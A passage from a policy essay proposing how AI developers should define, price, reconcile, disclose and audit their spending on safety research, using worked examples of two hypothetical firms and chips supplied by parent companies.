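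Westover and Sheffield offer a more practical standard: a definition that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way, even if they disagreed about how useful each activity was for capabilities. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they prefer a more complicated one, partly because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out useful capabilities work.

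A separate joint line answers much of the objection, because the firm no longer has to decide whether mixed work is "really" safety. Suppose A books a $100 million project that makes a model more honest and more useful as safety research, and B books the same project as joint training. Their research figures differ by one percentage point of total costs, but the sum of the two lines is the same for both firms. Dean and Larsen would put such a project under capabilities, where they count work that benefits both safety and capabilities. That is sensible for enforcing a slowdown, but it would hide A's $900 million of joint training.

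The objection still has some force, because the joint line borders ordinary capabilities work and a firm could try to report a lot of product development there. So the scheme should, by default, put doubtful research on the joint line instead of the safety line, and doubtful joint work in the remainder. These defaults will understate some firms' safety work. I think that is better than overstating it, because a firm whose work is understated has good reason to produce the evidence.

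One of Westover and Sheffield's principles doesn't work for reporting safety spending. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense if they want to restrict compute. But ten researchers who read model outputs all day use very little compute and might cost $5 million a year.

### Rules for the figures

Even if firms agreed on every line, they could still mislead readers with their choice of base. A spends 3% of its total costs on safety research and B spends 5%. But if A's research and development (R&D) budget is $4 billion and B's is $8 billion, the same spending is 7.5% of A's R&D budget and about 6.3% of B's. Both firms should state the base beside every percentage and publish the amount spent. Total operating costs are the safest main base, since they don't depend on what a firm calls research. If firms also want to use R&D spending as a base, Chan and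 colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of R&D could make the figures easier to compare.

Each line should give money, compute and staff side by side. If researchers cost $500,000 a year and compute costs $2 an hour, the two firms' safety research might look like this:

| Safety research | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $300 million | $500 million |
| Compute | 75 million chip-hours | 200 million chip-hours |
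| Full-time equivalent staff | 300 | 200 |

B spends two-thirds more money and uses far more compute, but A has half as many people again.

Firms should charge each line only for the compute it uses, and put idle chips in the remainder. Dean and Larsen report idle compute separately, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use. If a firm could charge idle chips to safety, it could raise its reported safety spending by reserving a cluster for safety researchers and leaving it switched off half the time.

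For grants and outside testing, only the organisation that pays counts the money, and only after it has paid, as in G-FINDER. If A pays a testing company $20 million and the tester spends $5 million of that on access to A's models, A should enter only $15 million under evaluation work, because the other $5 million has come back to A. A grant to a university is reported under the category that matches the work, so a grant for interpretability counts as safety research.

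The six lines and the remainder should also reconcile to the firm's audited total, much as gold miners reconcile their costs. For A, the auditor would check that the pay, computing bills and other costs on all the lines add up to $10 billion. This would catch a firm that counted the same salary under both research and evaluation, but not one that put a project on the wrong line. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures where false reporting carries penalties, initially in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later perhaps in their financial disclosures. A reconciled spending table would fit fairly naturally into those financial disclosures.

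Finally, firms should restate past figures when definitions change. Suppose they first count the cost of developing new monitors as monitoring, then move it to safety research. If that shifts $100 million at A, its research line rises from $300 million to $400 million without any new research. A should recalculate at least the previous three years and publish both versions for the year of the change. To do this, it must keep project records, because totals can't be re-sorted.

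### Chips from a parent company

Money figures are harder to compare when a developer belongs to a larger company that supplies its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind probably pays less than half as much for the same computing capacity as a company that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider. Google mostly uses chips it designs itself, and DeepMind doesn't pay a profit margin to an outside cloud company. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's cost at under $1 an hour for capacity equivalent to one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

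A lower price affects the dollar amount and the percentage differently. In the following example, two developers do identical work with identical staff. Each uses a billion chip-hours for research, 100 million of them for safety:

| Millions of US dollars | Rents chips at $2 an hour | Parent charges $0.90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | 200 | 90 |
| Safety researchers' pay | 200 | 200 |
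| **Safety research** | **400** | **290** |
| All research compute | 2,000 | 900 |
| All researchers' pay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **All research** | **3,000** | **1,900** |
| Safety's share | 13% | 15% |

The developer with cheap chips appears to spend $110 million less on safety but to give safety a larger share of its budget. This is because safety gets a fifth of the pay but only a tenth of the compute, and cheap chips make compute a smaller part of the budget.

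A parent company can also choose its internal prices. If it charged safety researchers the market price of $2 an hour and everyone else $0.90, safety's share of research compute costs would rise from 10% to about 20%. Firms should therefore use one price for all work on the same type of chip, and publish it. They should also calculate a second figure at a common reference price. At $2 an hour, both developers in the table would report $400 million.

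Two developers can even record different costs for using the same data centre. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, ran its models in Colossus 1, which its parent company SpaceX owns. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's cost for a safety experiment there now includes any profit SpaceX makes on the rent, whereas SpaceXAI would presumably have recorded only depreciation and running costs.

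Chip-hours avoid the price problem, but different chips do different amounts of work in an hour. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing how many simple operations each can perform in theory. Actual performance may differ, so firms should publish the conversion rates they use, as Dean and Larsen recommend.

Parent companies complicate the base too. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used between a third and four-fifths of Meta's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Meta used much of the rest to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. If the lab used 5% of its compute for safety, that would be 1.7% to 4% of Meta's total. Readers need to know whether a percentage refers to the lab or to the whole group.

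The parent's audited accounts may not help much. Alphabet reported $16.76 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025. It says these mainly reflect shared AI research, but they also include philanthropy, legal costs and some fines. SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X. Each parent would have to publish a separate total for its AI developer before anyone could reconcile the six lines to that total.

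Independent developers can also differ in how they account for compute. When cloud companies run Anthropic's models for their own customers, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue from the equivalent Microsoft products and did not pay for the compute. If Firm A had to add $1 billion of such compute to its costs, its narrow safety share would fall from 7% to 6.4%. Firms should either all leave this compute out or show it separately.

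### Who would see the six lines

Firms could publish the lines under their own names, give them to a regulator in confidence, or have a third-party collector publish grouped totals:

| Form of disclosure | What rivals learn | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public, by firm | Each firm's spending on every line | Whether a firm kept its pledge, how its spending changed and how it compares with others |
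| Confidential, to a regulator | Nothing, unless the figures leak | Only what the regulator chooses to confirm |
| Grouped totals | The industry's spending, and possibly one another's | Whether the industry as a whole spent more or less |

If A and B were the only contributors, each could work out the other's spending from the grouped totals, while readers would learn very little about either.

If the figures were public, A's rivals would see its $900 million of joint training and might use it to guess how much A spends on the later stages of training, which is probably the most sensitive information in the table. They would learn less about A's products from its spending on safety research and general security. Chan and colleagues prefer confidential reporting of compute because of a similar concern.

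Lifland, like Dean and Larsen, cares more about companies being able to prove what they do with their compute. Dean and Larsen imagine a public disclosure every two weeks. Disclosing that often may be necessary to police a slowdown, but checking a safety budget doesn't require such recent figures, which are also more useful to competitors. An annual table, published perhaps a year late, would be enough to check most pledges.

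I would publish the six spending lines by firm and keep the project records confidential. Readers could then compare the firms, and an auditor or regulator could check whether each project was on the right line. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random with more weight on those that use more compute. An auditor could sample the safety research line the same way without publishing the descriptions.

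The sample would catch large errors much more reliably than small ones. If misfiled projects used 10% of the compute on that line, the chance of picking none of them in 30 draws would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they used 2%, the chance would be about 55%. An auditor would also need to sample by salary cost, because sampling by compute would rarely pick a misfiled project with many researchers and few chips.
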